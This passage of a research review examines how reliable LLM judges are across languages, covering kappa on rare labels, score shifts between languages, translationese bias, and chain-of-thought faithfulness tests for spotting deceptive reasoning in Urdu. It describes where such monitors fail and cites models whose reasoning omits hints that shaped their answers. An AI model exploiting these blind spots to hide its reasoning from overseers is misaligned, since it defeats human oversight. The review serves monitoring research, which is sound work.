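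*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) includes an English comparison, which most of these studies lack. GPT-5.1 sorted turns in medical conversations into categories, and two people did the same for ten conversations per language. The model's agreement with the averaged human labels was 0.85 in English, 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu. The difference looks like a small competence gap, but ten conversations per language are too few to measure it precisely.

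The best figures come from Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They used Gemma 4, an open 31-billion-parameter model from Google, to decide whether other models had refused a request. In each of five Indian languages, one native speaker reviewed 320 of Gemma's labels. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the languages. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise. The kappas are also probably too high, because reviewers could see Gemma's label before deciding, and people tend to accept an answer they have been shown.

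Telugu was the exception, with a kappa of 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements. Each prompt had up to 20 responses, from four models under five conditions, so one dispute about how to treat a prompt could recur many times. The low agreement may therefore be due more to those four prompts than to Telugu generally. Garg and colleagues also had a second judge, GPT-6 Luna, label a larger sample. Its kappa with Gemma was at least 0.86 in every language, including Telugu, so comparing the two models did not reveal the problem the native speaker found.

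*Script Gap* (2025) comes closest to testing how well judges assess reasoning. An LLM judge read patients' messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters, along with another model's reasoning about them, and assessed whether that model had interpreted the messages correctly. The judge's agreement with human annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.49 in Nepali to 0.79 in Marathi, with 20 items per language. But a judge can do this task by comparing the facts in the two texts, without assessing whether the reasoning is honest.

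Judges can also agree closely with human annotators when the task doesn't require them to read the low-resource language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back again. Three small LLM judges compared the two English versions, and their average score correlated at 0.78 with the average score from three professional annotators. Because the judges read only English, this correlation is weak evidence of how well they would read Kinyarwanda. Burkert and colleagues chose this design because they consider judges unreliable when reading low-resource languages directly.

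Their other test suggests that models newer than GPT-4 are still lenient towards flawed text. They asked over 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages contained grammatical errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and the models' mistakes were mostly errors they had missed. Burkert and colleagues had selected sentences that models found hard, so models should do better on ordinary text. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) found that larger judges tracked human ratings better than smaller ones in almost every language, but still reported limitations in low-resource languages.

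### Rare labels

Raw agreement is most misleading when the label of interest is rare, as deception usually is. Suppose a reader finds 5 deceptive chains in a sample of 100, and two judges score the same sample:

| | Judge that never flags | Judge that flags 12 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive chains caught | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Honest chains wrongly flagged | 0 of 95 | 8 of 95 |
| Verdicts that match the reader's | 95 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
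| Kappa | 0 | 0.43 |

The judge that never flags anything has the higher raw agreement, at 95%, but it is useless because chance alone would produce that figure. The other judge is useful, even though two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

The Hindi result in *Script Gap* shows that a high agreement rate can rest on very little evidence. The judge and the annotators agreed on 19 of 20 items (95%), with a kappa of 0.64. Those figures are possible only if both sides gave the rarer label to exactly one of the same items. If the judge had labeled that item differently, raw agreement would still have been 90%, but kappa would have fallen to about 0.

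Skewed labels can also make human agreement look poor. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), people and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked items from translated conversations as satisfied or not. The human annotators agreed with each other on 68.6% of the Bengali items, but their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.125. The paper attributes the low kappa to skewed labels and argues that it doesn't show that people answered at random. On the items that several people marked, most annotators said yes about 80% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about two thirds.

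That is correct, but 68.6% doesn't show that they told good items from bad ones either, since people who answered yes to 80% of items without reading them would agree about as often. Gemini's score has the same problem. It agreed with people on 72.5% of Bengali verdicts, but a judge that always answered yes would have matched the majority on nearly 80% of the shared items. If the other items had a similar share of yes verdicts, Gemini's raw agreement was lower than that judge's would have been, though Gemini may have caught failures that such a judge would miss.

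Kappa alone can't show why agreement is low, because the judge may be unable to distinguish the labels or the sample may have too few examples of the rare label. Sensitivity and specificity separate misses from false alarms, but the sample must include enough deceptive chains. If the judge catches 4 of 5, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Having the Urdu reader score more of the flagged chains, then weighting the results back to the full sample, would improve the count of false alarms. To find the misses, she would still have to read many chains that the judge passed.

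### When native readers disagree

Native readers also disagree with each other, which is one objection to treating them as a gold standard. In the study by Watts and colleagues, the kappa between readers was 0.54 for pairwise choices and 0.49 for scores. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* reports 0.68 in Hindi and 0.72 in Telugu. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or a vague rubric, and some from difficult tasks. Annotators in the study by Watts and colleagues had to search the web to check for made-up facts, and some found the idea of a hallucination tricky. Some texts can also be read in two ways, so there may be no single correct label for a judge to match.

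Human disagreement limits how well a judge can agree with a reader, but that limit can be higher than the agreement between readers. Suppose half the chains are deceptive, and two readers each label 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. They'll agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), for a kappa of 0.64. A perfect judge would agree with either reader 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.80. Under these assumptions, a judge's highest possible kappa with one reader is the square root of the kappa between the two readers.

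So a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still have plenty of room to improve. Readers' pointwise scores in the Indian languages agreed at 0.49, so by the same rough rule a judge could reach about 0.7 against a single reader. GPT-4 reached 0.31, even though Watts and colleagues compared it with the combined verdict of three readers, which should contain fewer errors than one person's. That comparison also makes GPT-4's pairwise result, 0.49 against 0.54 for readers, look closer to human performance than it was.

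LLM judges can agree with one another more than people do without being more accurate. In *M-GATE*, the three judges scored 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, while the three professional annotators scored 0.69. The judges may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have shared tendencies that the annotators didn't.

Random disagreement between readers also can't explain a judge whose errors lean mostly one way. If two readers differ at random, each will flag roughly as many chains that the other passes, so their overall rates will be similar. In the invented Urdu table, the judge alone flagged 22 chains and the reader alone flagged 6. If each had been equally likely to flag the chains they disagreed on, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The reader might be unusually lenient. But if a second reader also flags about 10%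 of the chains, ordinary human disagreement is unlikely to explain the judge's 18%, even if the two readers often differ about which chains to flag.

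## How scores change when only the language changes

A team without a native reader can still test whether a judge scores two languages alike. The test usually uses parallel content, which is the same text in several languages with a checked translation. The judge scores each version, and if the translation kept the meaning, any systematic difference in scores comes from the language.

Some judges are erratic, too harsh on one Urdu text and too lenient on the next. Others lean one way and produce a score shift, a systematic rise or fall that comes from the language of a text and not from its content. Suppose two judges each decide whether 100 answers are good enough, once in English and once in Urdu:

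| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts in both languages | 20 | 30 |
| Accepts only in English | 10 | 0 |
| Accepts only in Urdu | 10 | 20 |
| Accepts in neither | 60 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate in English | 30% | 30% |
| Acceptance rate in Urdu | 30% | 50% |
| Kappa between the languages | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Each judge gives 20 answers a different verdict in Urdu. Judge A's changes cancel out, so a team that only needs the pass rate gets the same figure in both languages. Judge B's changes would lead the team to report that the Urdu answers are much better. Yet judge B has the higher kappa, so a good kappa doesn't rule out a shift in the pass rate.

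### Consistency across 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge answers to five kinds of task, including reading questions, maths problems and summaries. The tasks cover 25 languages, not including Urdu, but the dialogue task covers only four. The instructions were in English. Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between them.

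The reported average kappa is about 0.3, but the detailed results average lower, about 0.24 when the judge answered yes or no and 0.17 when it gave a grade from 1 to 5. GPT-4o had the best single result, 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts on summaries.

These kappas are hard to interpret because every answer the judges scored was a correct reference answer. A perfect judge would accept all of them in every language, and its kappa would be undefined (0 / 0). GPT-3.5 came close on the reading questions, accepting 98% of the answers, and its kappa of 0.14 implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o accepted only 66% of the summaries, and its kappa of 0.54, the best in the study, implies that its verdicts matched about 79% of the time. GPT-4o's verdicts on the summaries therefore changed with the language far more often than GPT-3.5's did on the reading questions,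 despite the higher kappa.

The maths results are more worrying. Llama 3.3 accepted 64% of the correct answers, and its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 59% of the time, compared with 54% expected by chance. Fu and Liu also measured each language's agreement with English. On the reading questions, the kappas for German and Spanish were between 0.30 and 0.61. On the maths problems, the kappa between Llama 3.3's English and Telugu verdicts was 0.002.

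Neither size nor multilingual training clearly helped. Qwen 2.5 showed no steady trend from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and its 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest on translations. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, did no better than the general models. Still, GPT-4o's kappas on yes-or-no judgments averaged about twice GPT-3.5's, so some newer models do better. The largest open models in the study had about 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger ones.

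The wording of the instructions mattered too. When GPT-4o had to explain its grades on the reading questions, kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Adding detailed rules for each grade then lowered it to 0.22. The same changes made almost no difference on translations. A team that writes a long English rubric for deceptive reasoning can't assume that more detail will make the scores more consistent across languages.

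High consistency can also come from verdicts that are wrong in every language, as Fu and Liu point out. Translation keeps an argument's content, so a judge that can't work out the shares in the inheritance problem may accept the same faulty working in English and in Urdu. A judge that rewards length or a confident tone will also often make the same mistake in both languages, because those features survive translation. GPT-4o rejected a third of the reference summaries, so either many of those summaries are poor or GPT-4o was too strict in most languages at once.

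Inconsistent verdicts are easier to interpret than consistent ones. If a judge accepts an answer in English and rejects a faithful Urdu translation, one of the verdicts must be wrong, but the team can't tell which without an answer key or a human reader.

### The same responses in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) looked for a shift in scores between languages, using questions and responses from RewardBench, an English test set for judges, and its multilingual version. Together, the two sets cover 23 languages. The material includes ordinary chat, harder chat meant to trip up a judge, safety, and reasoning, which here means maths and code.

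Four prompted judges scored the responses from 1 to 5. Four reward models scored them too. A reward model is a model that developers train to output a single number for the quality of a response, usually so that they can use the number to train a chatbot. These are some of the averages:

| Language | Prompted judges, all tasks (1 to 5) | Prompted judges, reasoning only | Reward models, all tasks (standardised) |
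|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 3.70 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | 3.57 | −0.14 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 3.46 | 0.22 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | 3.47 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | 3.37 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | 3.34 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | 3.38 | −0.07 |

Zhou and colleagues found that the same responses scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in Hindi than in English or Italian, a large difference on a five-point scale. The models gave higher scores to responses in languages with less training text, which is unexpected because models generally perform worse in those languages. For the reward models, the Spearman correlation between a language's average score and its share of web pages was −0.81. A value of −1 would mean that ranking the languages by score exactly reversed their ranking by web pages. The link was weaker for the prompted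 judges, whose scores placed Japanese sixth of 23 languages despite its large share of the web.

A shift like this matters most when someone applies a threshold. For each model and task, Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages at the median score and counted responses above it as accepted. The reward models' acceptance rates differed between the most and least accepted languages by 43 percentage points on the harder chat questions, 37 on safety and 20 on reasoning. These are probably averages over the four reward models, because one of them, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, had a larger safety gap of 44 points between English (23% accepted) and Ukrainian (67%).

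One safety question was why free speech leads to hate speech. Skywork-LLaMA-8B scored a response that accepts this premise at −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and at +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. In both languages, it gave a higher score to a response that challenges the premise.

Several details of the study limit what these figures mean:

- The averages cover only the response in each pair that the test set marks as worse. They show that judges are more generous to weaker responses in some languages, which may not hold for good ones.
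- The prompted judges received their instructions in the language of the response, so their shift may partly reflect differences between the translated instructions. The reward models received no instructions, so this can't explain their shift.
- Zhou and colleagues say that professionals translated all the material and people validated it. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, describe the same multilingual test set as machine-translated. If they are right, part of the shift may come from what the translation did to the responses.

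The shift also varies from judge to judge. M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight trained for multilingual judging, gave the reasoning responses an average of 3.04 in English, its highest for any language, and 2.83 in Hindi. On safety, it gave 2.43 in English and 1.67 in Arabic. For some pairs of judges, scores across the 23 languages were almost uncorrelated. A team therefore can't assume that the shift it measures in one judge will be the same in another.

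### What this says about Urdu and about stronger judges

Urdu is not among the 23 languages, but it might also score near the top, since the prompted judges gave their highest scores to Hindi, its close relative, and their third highest to Persian, which uses a similar script. Resource level alone doesn't determine a language's place. Indonesian and Hebrew are in the same resource class as Urdu, yet the reward models scored Indonesian almost as low as English and put Hebrew second from the top. Script may matter too, since many of the generously scored languages use a non-Latin script.

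Zhou and colleagues classify 17 of the study's languages as high-resource, including Hindi and Persian, six as mid-resource, and none as low-resource. "Lower-resource" in the title means having a smaller share of the web than English or French. Extending the trend to Yoruba is guesswork, because a judge may behave quite differently in a language it can barely process than in one it processes fairly well.

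They also tested two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on safety and the harder chat questions. Average scores differed between languages by up to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and up to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3 reasoned before scoring. Acceptance rates differed by 14 to 33 percentage points. Neither model was among the strongest available when the study appeared in July 2026, although the study calls them frontier models. The shift therefore persists in these newer judges, but the results don't establish whether the best current judges have it.

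### Why pairwise accuracy misses a shift

Developers usually check reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. A simple equation shows why this check can miss a shift completely. Let q(x) be the score that response x deserves for its content, and let b(ℓ) be the amount that a judge adds for language ℓ:

score(x, ℓ) = q(x) + b(ℓ)

If responses A and B are in the same language, the language term cancels when the judge compares them:

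score(A, ℓ) − score(B, ℓ) = q(A) − q(B)

The judge puts A and B in the same order whatever the language term is. With a common threshold T, nothing cancels. A response passes if q(x) + b(ℓ) is above T, which is the same as asking whether q(x) is above T − b(ℓ). Adding half a point to every Urdu score is equivalent to lowering the bar for Urdu by half a point. Here is an example with b = 0 for English, b = 0.5 for Urdu and a threshold of 3.2:

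| | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Score of response A, which deserves 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Score of response B, which deserves 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| A's lead over B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Responses that pass | A | A and B |

Pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages, but twice as many responses pass in Urdu. A change of language can also shift scores across the hypothetical team's cut-off of 7, though on that team's scale a high score indicates deception.

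In Zhou and colleagues' detailed results, only one of the eight models averages above 90% pairwise accuracy over the chat and safety sets, although they present accuracy as uniformly above 90% while acceptance rates diverge. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, for example, picks the better chat response 99% of the time in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Pairwise accuracy can therefore show that a model judges some languages less well, but it doesn't capture the shift in acceptance rates, which differed by up to 34 points even among models and languages with accuracy above 95%.

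The equation is also too simple. To see how much a constant language term explains, Zhou and colleagues subtracted each language's average deviation from every score in that language. The average gap in reward models' acceptance rates fell from 33.4 points to 11.6. They also report that the correction removed all the variation between the languages' average scores, but subtracting the averages always does that. No constant can account for the remaining 11.6 points. Some languages have a wider spread of scores than others, and some individual responses gain or lose more than the rest when the language changes. These differences between responses made up 18.8% of the variance in the corrected scores. Uneven translation of particular items may explain some of it.

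### A shifted scale or a squeezed one

Suppose a judge gives a good English answer 4.5 and a bad one 1.5. If it gives the Urdu versions 5.0 and 2.0, it has shifted the scale. If it gives them 4.0 and 2.5, it has squeezed the scale, as one might expect from a judge that has trouble telling good Urdu answers from bad ones.

Son and colleagues had LLM judges score reading tests in 122 languages. The good response was a human-translated test, and the bad one mixed passages, questions and answer options from different tests. In lower-resource languages, good responses scored lower and bad responses scored higher, so the gap between them narrowed.

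Son and colleagues measure this with the Language Consistency Index. It takes the gap between the average good and bad scores in each language, divides it by the largest gap in any language, and averages the results. The squeezed judge in the example has gaps of 3 in English and 1.5 in Urdu, so its index is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. The shifted judge has a gap of 3 in both languages, so its index is 1. Son and colleagues describe 1 as the score of a perfectly fair judge, but the index subtracts scores within the same language, which cancels the language term, as pairwise accuracy does.

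Squeezing scores into a narrower range might explain much of the pattern in the 23 languages. Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of only the weaker responses, which squeezing would raise. They also found that the reward models' scores were most spread out in English and least spread out in Persian, Turkish and Hindi.

But a pull towards the middle of the scale can't explain everything. Aya Expanse gave the weaker responses in ordinary chat an average of 4.42 in English and 4.64 in Hindi. The English average was already near the top of the scale, so a pull towards the middle would have lowered the Hindi average. Comparing the average scores of the better responses too would help test this explanation. Zhou and colleagues must have had those scores, since they needed them to calculate pairwise accuracy, but they left them out of their published averages.

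### What uncertainty explains

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty makes it a more generous judge in a language it reads less well. A model trained on little good writing in a language may apply a looser standard than it would in English.

They measured uncertainty by how surprising each response was to the language model underneath the reward model. Such a model assigns a probability to every token, given the text before it. Adding up the negative logarithms of those probabilities gives the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

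NLL = −Σ log P(token | text before it)

Predictable text has a low total across its tokens. For one reward model, the same content had an average total of 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew. Zhou and colleagues used the total because tokenizers split less familiar languages into more pieces, so dividing by the number of tokens hides the difference. The average per token was about 34 in both languages.

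Languages with more surprising text received higher scores. The correlation was 0.81 with all four reward models combined, and between 0.35 and 0.67 for each model separately. For two prompted judges, uncertainty was measured without token probabilities, by how much five sampled judgments of the same response differed in meaning. These judges also tended to give higher scores in languages where their judgments differed more, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68.

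But uncertainty doesn't account for the whole shift. Zhou and colleagues predicted each reward model's scores from NLL alone, then added language as a second predictor, which improved the prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. NLL and language together explained between 1.5% and about 25% of the variation in individual scores, so most of the variation came from something else, presumably the content.

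If uncertainty itself raised scores, surprising English responses should also score higher than predictable English ones. Within a language, all four reward models tended to give more surprising responses higher scores on reasoning, but three of the four tended to give them lower scores on ordinary chat. Total NLL grows with the length of a response, so this test may partly measure whether a model gives long answers higher scores.

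The familiarity explanation is weakest for maths and code. On those tasks, the language-level correlation between negative log-likelihood (NLL) and score ranged from −0.66 for one reward model to +0.46 for another. Less familiar languages also tend to have less web text and a different script, and 23 languages are too few to separate these causes reliably.

### When one answer is in English

The equation makes a prediction about pairs that mix languages. If A is in Urdu and B is in English, the language terms no longer cancel:

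score(A, Urdu) − score(B, English) = q(A) − q(B) + b(Urdu) − b(English)

A judge that adds more to Urdu scores should therefore favour the Urdu answer when the two answers are close in quality. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often do the opposite.

They gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The languages include Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba but not Urdu. For each question, the judge saw the correct answer and a wrong one, with one of them in English, and had to choose the better. The prompt told it to ignore the language of the answers. The measure of preference is a subtraction:

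English preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

Every pair contains one English answer and one Yoruba answer, so a judge that only has trouble understanding Yoruba should lose accuracy whichever answer is correct. If its accuracy is 90% when the English answer is correct and 70% when the Yoruba answer is correct, it is choosing English too often.

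Judges favoured the English answer in most cases when the question was in English, but their preferences differed when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse almost always favoured the English answer, M-Prometheus almost always favoured the one in the other language, and the preferences of other judges depended on which language it was. To save money, the study showed GPT-5.1 the answers in only one order, so a preference for the first or second position could have affected its result.

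When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models scored close to chance. Judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, although Italian has less text on the web, so similarity to English may matter as well as the amount of training text.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also used perplexity, a measure based on the average surprise per token, to test whether judges just prefer text that is easier to predict. In detailed results for M-Prometheus, the judge's preference for lower-perplexity answers was weak, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Perplexity left the most unexplained in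 low-resource languages such as Yoruba. These measurements are somewhat noisy because GPT-4.1 first rewrote the answers to match each judge's usual style.

### When one text is a machine translation

A judge can also favor one of two texts in the same language. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied translationese, the slightly unnatural wording that translation leaves behind. They machine-translated reference texts, which people had written or translated, into another language and back. The judge then compared each original with its machine version in both orders. Their measure, bias severity, is the share of consistent choices that went to the machine version.

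For GPT-4o, severity was low in high-resource languages and rose as resources fell. The detailed figures come from a harder test in which the machine version also contains an error, so choosing it is always a mistake. These are the results for the base model that Zhang and colleagues started from, before they trained it to resist the bias:

| | Open-ended answers | Reading tests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.045 | 0.072 |
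| Urdu | 0.139 | 0.099 |
| Average of the low-resource languages | 0.272 | 0.126 |
| Highest in any language | 0.472 (Yoruba) | 0.168 (Pashto) |

A severity below 0.5 means the judge chose the human version more often than the machine version. In Urdu it did so about 86% and 90% of the time. That is far from a general preference for machine translation, though its errors on open-ended answers were three times as common in Urdu as in English. In Yoruba it chose the human version little more than half the time.

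Translated wording may not explain some of these errors. In one published example from this test, the faulty answer matches the human text word for word except in its last clause, so a judge that chooses it has missed a change in meaning. The test without added errors measures a preference for style more directly, although some of its "human" texts are themselves translations.

Zhang and colleagues found that judges chose the machine version more often when it was easier to predict from an English translation and when the model's internal representation of it was closer to its representation of English text. Both are correlations, but they suggest Urdu prose with English phrasing may have an advantage over more natural Urdu.

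### How these results can all be true

Aya Expanse 32B appears to have opposite biases under different scoring methods. When it scored weaker responses one at a time, it gave higher average scores in Hindi than in English on all four types of task, but when it chose between an English answer and one in another language, it almost always chose the English one. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the direction of the bias varies.

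Scoring one response and comparing two may call for different standards. A judge scoring a single Hindi response has no other response to compare it with, so it may use a loose standard based on typical Hindi responses. When the judge compares that response with an English one, it applies the same standard to both, which favors the more familiar text. If so, b(ℓ) depends on the task as well as the judge, and a bonus for Hindi in pointwise scores may not carry over to mixed pairs.

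A score adjustment that depends only on language affects two Urdu texts equally. The judge can still favour the one with more predictable wording, which would help machine translations. The reward models' results on ordinary chat are also consistent with this. Hindi and Hebrew scored higher overall, but within a language, three of the four models tended to give less predictable responses lower scores.

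Differences in answer quality may explain another apparent contradiction. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite earlier pointwise studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give low-resource languages lower scores. But Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so a judge that misread one could only mark it down. Zhou and colleagues used only the weaker responses, which left plenty of room for a misreading to raise the score. A judge that uses a narrower range of scores in low-resource languages, marking good answers down and weak ones up, would produce both results.

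This explanation is tentative because none of these studies ran all the comparisons on the same texts. To test it, the same judge would need to score good and bad responses in English and Urdu one at a time, then compare them in same-language and mixed-language pairs.

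## Judging whether written reasoning is faithful

The hypothetical team asked its judge how deceptive each Urdu chain of thought was. Many published studies instead report a faithfulness rate, which is how often the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Researchers measure this rate in three ways, and poor command of a language can distort each at a different point.

| Measure | What it shows | What has to handle the language well | What a native reader could settle |
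|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's opinion | Whether the chain seems to support the answer | The judge | Whether it seems to support the answer, but not whether the model used it |
| Hint test | Whether the chain mentions a planted hint that changed the answer | The model under test, and the judge or keyword list that looks for the mention | Whether the chain mentions the hint |
| Intervention test | Whether the answer changes when researchers cut or alter the chain | The model under test, and any model that edits the chain | Whether the edit was a good one; comparing the answers takes no reader |

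### A judge's opinion in Persian

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Persian Classification Tasks*, Yazdani, España-Bonet and colleagues (2026) had six open models classify Persian texts from 15 datasets by sentiment, topic, emotion or tone. The models received their instructions once in Persian and once in English. Llama 3.3 70B then judged whether each chain of thought logically supported the label the model had chosen.

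The judge rated nearly all the reasoning chains faithful. With English instructions, the share rated faithful was mostly between 90.9% and 100%, with one exception at 56.1%. With Persian instructions, it was mostly between 88% and 100%. Yazdani and colleagues conclude that the language of the instructions matters less than the dataset and the kind of model. But differences are hard to detect when most rates are so close to 100%. Yazdani and colleagues also don't report the language of the chains, which may differ from that of the instructions.

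To check the judge, the first author, a native Persian speaker, labelled a sample of chains from one dataset of emotional texts. The study gives the sample size as 100 chains across all six models in one place and 100 chains per model in another. It describes the agreement between judge and annotator as "fair" and later as "moderate", with no kappa or percentage in the text. On a widely used scale for kappa, "fair" means 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" means 0.41 to 0.60.

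Sample size matters because unfaithful chains were rare. On this dataset, with Persian instructions, the judge rated 97.6% of one model's chains and 93.7% of another's as faithful. At those rates, a sample of 100 chains would include only two to six that the judge marked unfaithful.

A second judge, Olmo 3 32B Think, produced the same broad pattern but ranked two small models in the opposite order when the instructions were in Persian. Yazdani and colleagues attribute the reversal to the limits of LLM judges.

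A judge's command of the language affects how well it reads both the chain and the text the chain discusses. One of the Persian texts was a phrase meaning "may his or her soul rest in peace", said when someone has died. Two chains gave it different emotion labels, and each supported its own label, so both were faithful in this sense although only one label was right. A judge might mark down the chain with the wrong label because it recognizes the phrase, or accept a far-fetched argument for that label because it doesn't. A native reader could correct either mistake.

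The same reader would also struggle to spot post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes to justify an answer it has already reached. Yazdani and colleagues put some of the unfaithful chains in this category. A reader may recognize a clumsy justification, but a good one looks just like reasoning that the model used.

They chose a judge because Shen and colleagues (2025) had found that LLM judges assessed faithfulness better than other methods, including interventions. Any such comparison needs correct labels to score the methods against. If people produced those labels by reading the reasoning chains, the comparison is biased towards judges, because they also work by reading.

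### What no reader can see

People are poor at telling from the text alone which parts of a reasoning chain mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants which step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one, and used interventions to establish the correct answers. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time.

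Hiring more native readers wouldn't solve this problem, even if they agreed with each other. High agreement is a reason to trust them about whether an Urdu reasoning chain mentions a professor, but a much weaker reason to trust them about whether the model used what it wrote.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) is slightly more encouraging. It measures how much each step affects the answer and then tries to identify the important steps from the text. This works reasonably well when the answer is wrong but hardly at all when it is right. Perhaps wrong answers often follow from a visible mistake in the reasoning. If so, a judge could appear better at this task in a language where the model makes more mistakes, even if the judge reads that language less well.

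### Finding the mention of a hint

A hint test avoids part of this problem by controlling one cause of the answer. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor. They can compare the two answers without knowing Urdu, but they need Urdu to write a hint the model will understand and to recognise a mention of it in the reasoning.

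*Lie to Me* (2026) checks in two stages whether a reasoning chain mentions the hint. A program first searches for English phrases such as "according to the professor" or "hint suggests" and counts the chain as faithful if it finds one. Otherwise, three LLM judges vote. These phrases would almost never appear in an Urdu chain, so nearly every case would go to the judges.

Translating the phrases would help only a little. An Urdu writer might put "in the professor's view" as *professor sāhib ke nazdīk*, in which *nazdīk* literally means "near". A keyword list would need to include that idiom, and a weak judge might think it describes the professor's location. A native reader would immediately recognise it as a mention of the professor's opinion.

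Even a fluent reader needs a rule for what counts as acknowledging a hint. A chain might mention the professor's opinion but disagree with it, or leave unclear whether that opinion affected the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of detecting an acknowledgement, using 498 questions and five kinds of hint, and finds that the faithfulness rate depends on the method even within this single benchmark. A team that detects acknowledgements with keywords in English and a judge in Urdu therefore can't compare the two rates.

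If a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, that also doesn't show that the chain was irrelevant to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives the example of a model asked whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model's chain argued that the coin would probably sink. With a professor's hint in the prompt, the chain's content changed, but it didn't mention the hint. The hint may have affected the answer through the argument, in which case the model used its reasoning but didn't disclose the hint that shaped it.

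Zaman and Srivastava therefore applied other tests, including an intervention test, to the chains that had failed the hint test, and found that a chain can pass one test and fail another. They also compared an LLM judge's detection of hints with human labels, which is the check a team would need to repeat in Urdu.

According to Resck and colleagues, Onyame and colleagues (2026) ran hint tests in several languages and found that adversarial hints go unmentioned in nearly all reasoning chains. That figure would be too high if the detector missed mentions in some of the languages.

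### Cutting and corrupting maths reasoning in 11 languages

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided LLM judges because a judge's own scores can vary with the language. For their main intervention tests, they used 250 primary-school maths problems that people had translated from English into ten other languages. They could therefore check each answer against an answer key.

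Getting the models to reason in the requested language was difficult. On a separate set of general-knowledge questions, R1-Qwen-14B, a model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, wrote only 2% of its sentences in Bengali when told to think in Bengali. When Zhao and colleagues started its reasoning with a Bengali sentence, the share rose to 94%, but accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. A team studying Urdu reasoning may therefore get English reasoning, or Urdu reasoning that the model would not otherwise have written.

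For the intervention tests, Zhao and colleagues used this technique to keep the reasoning in the intended language. They then removed a third of the chain or changed a number in its last sentence. Neither change requires much knowledge of the language, so there is little room for an incompetent editor to affect the result. The table gives the share of final answers that copied the wrong number:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Bengali | Thai | Swahili |
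|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 62% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 55% | 44% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 38% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their reasoning in other languages than in English. This describes R1-Qwen-32B well but the two Llama-based models less well. R1-Llama-8B copied the wrong number more often in English than in Thai or Swahili, and R1-Llama-70B copied it least often in Chinese.

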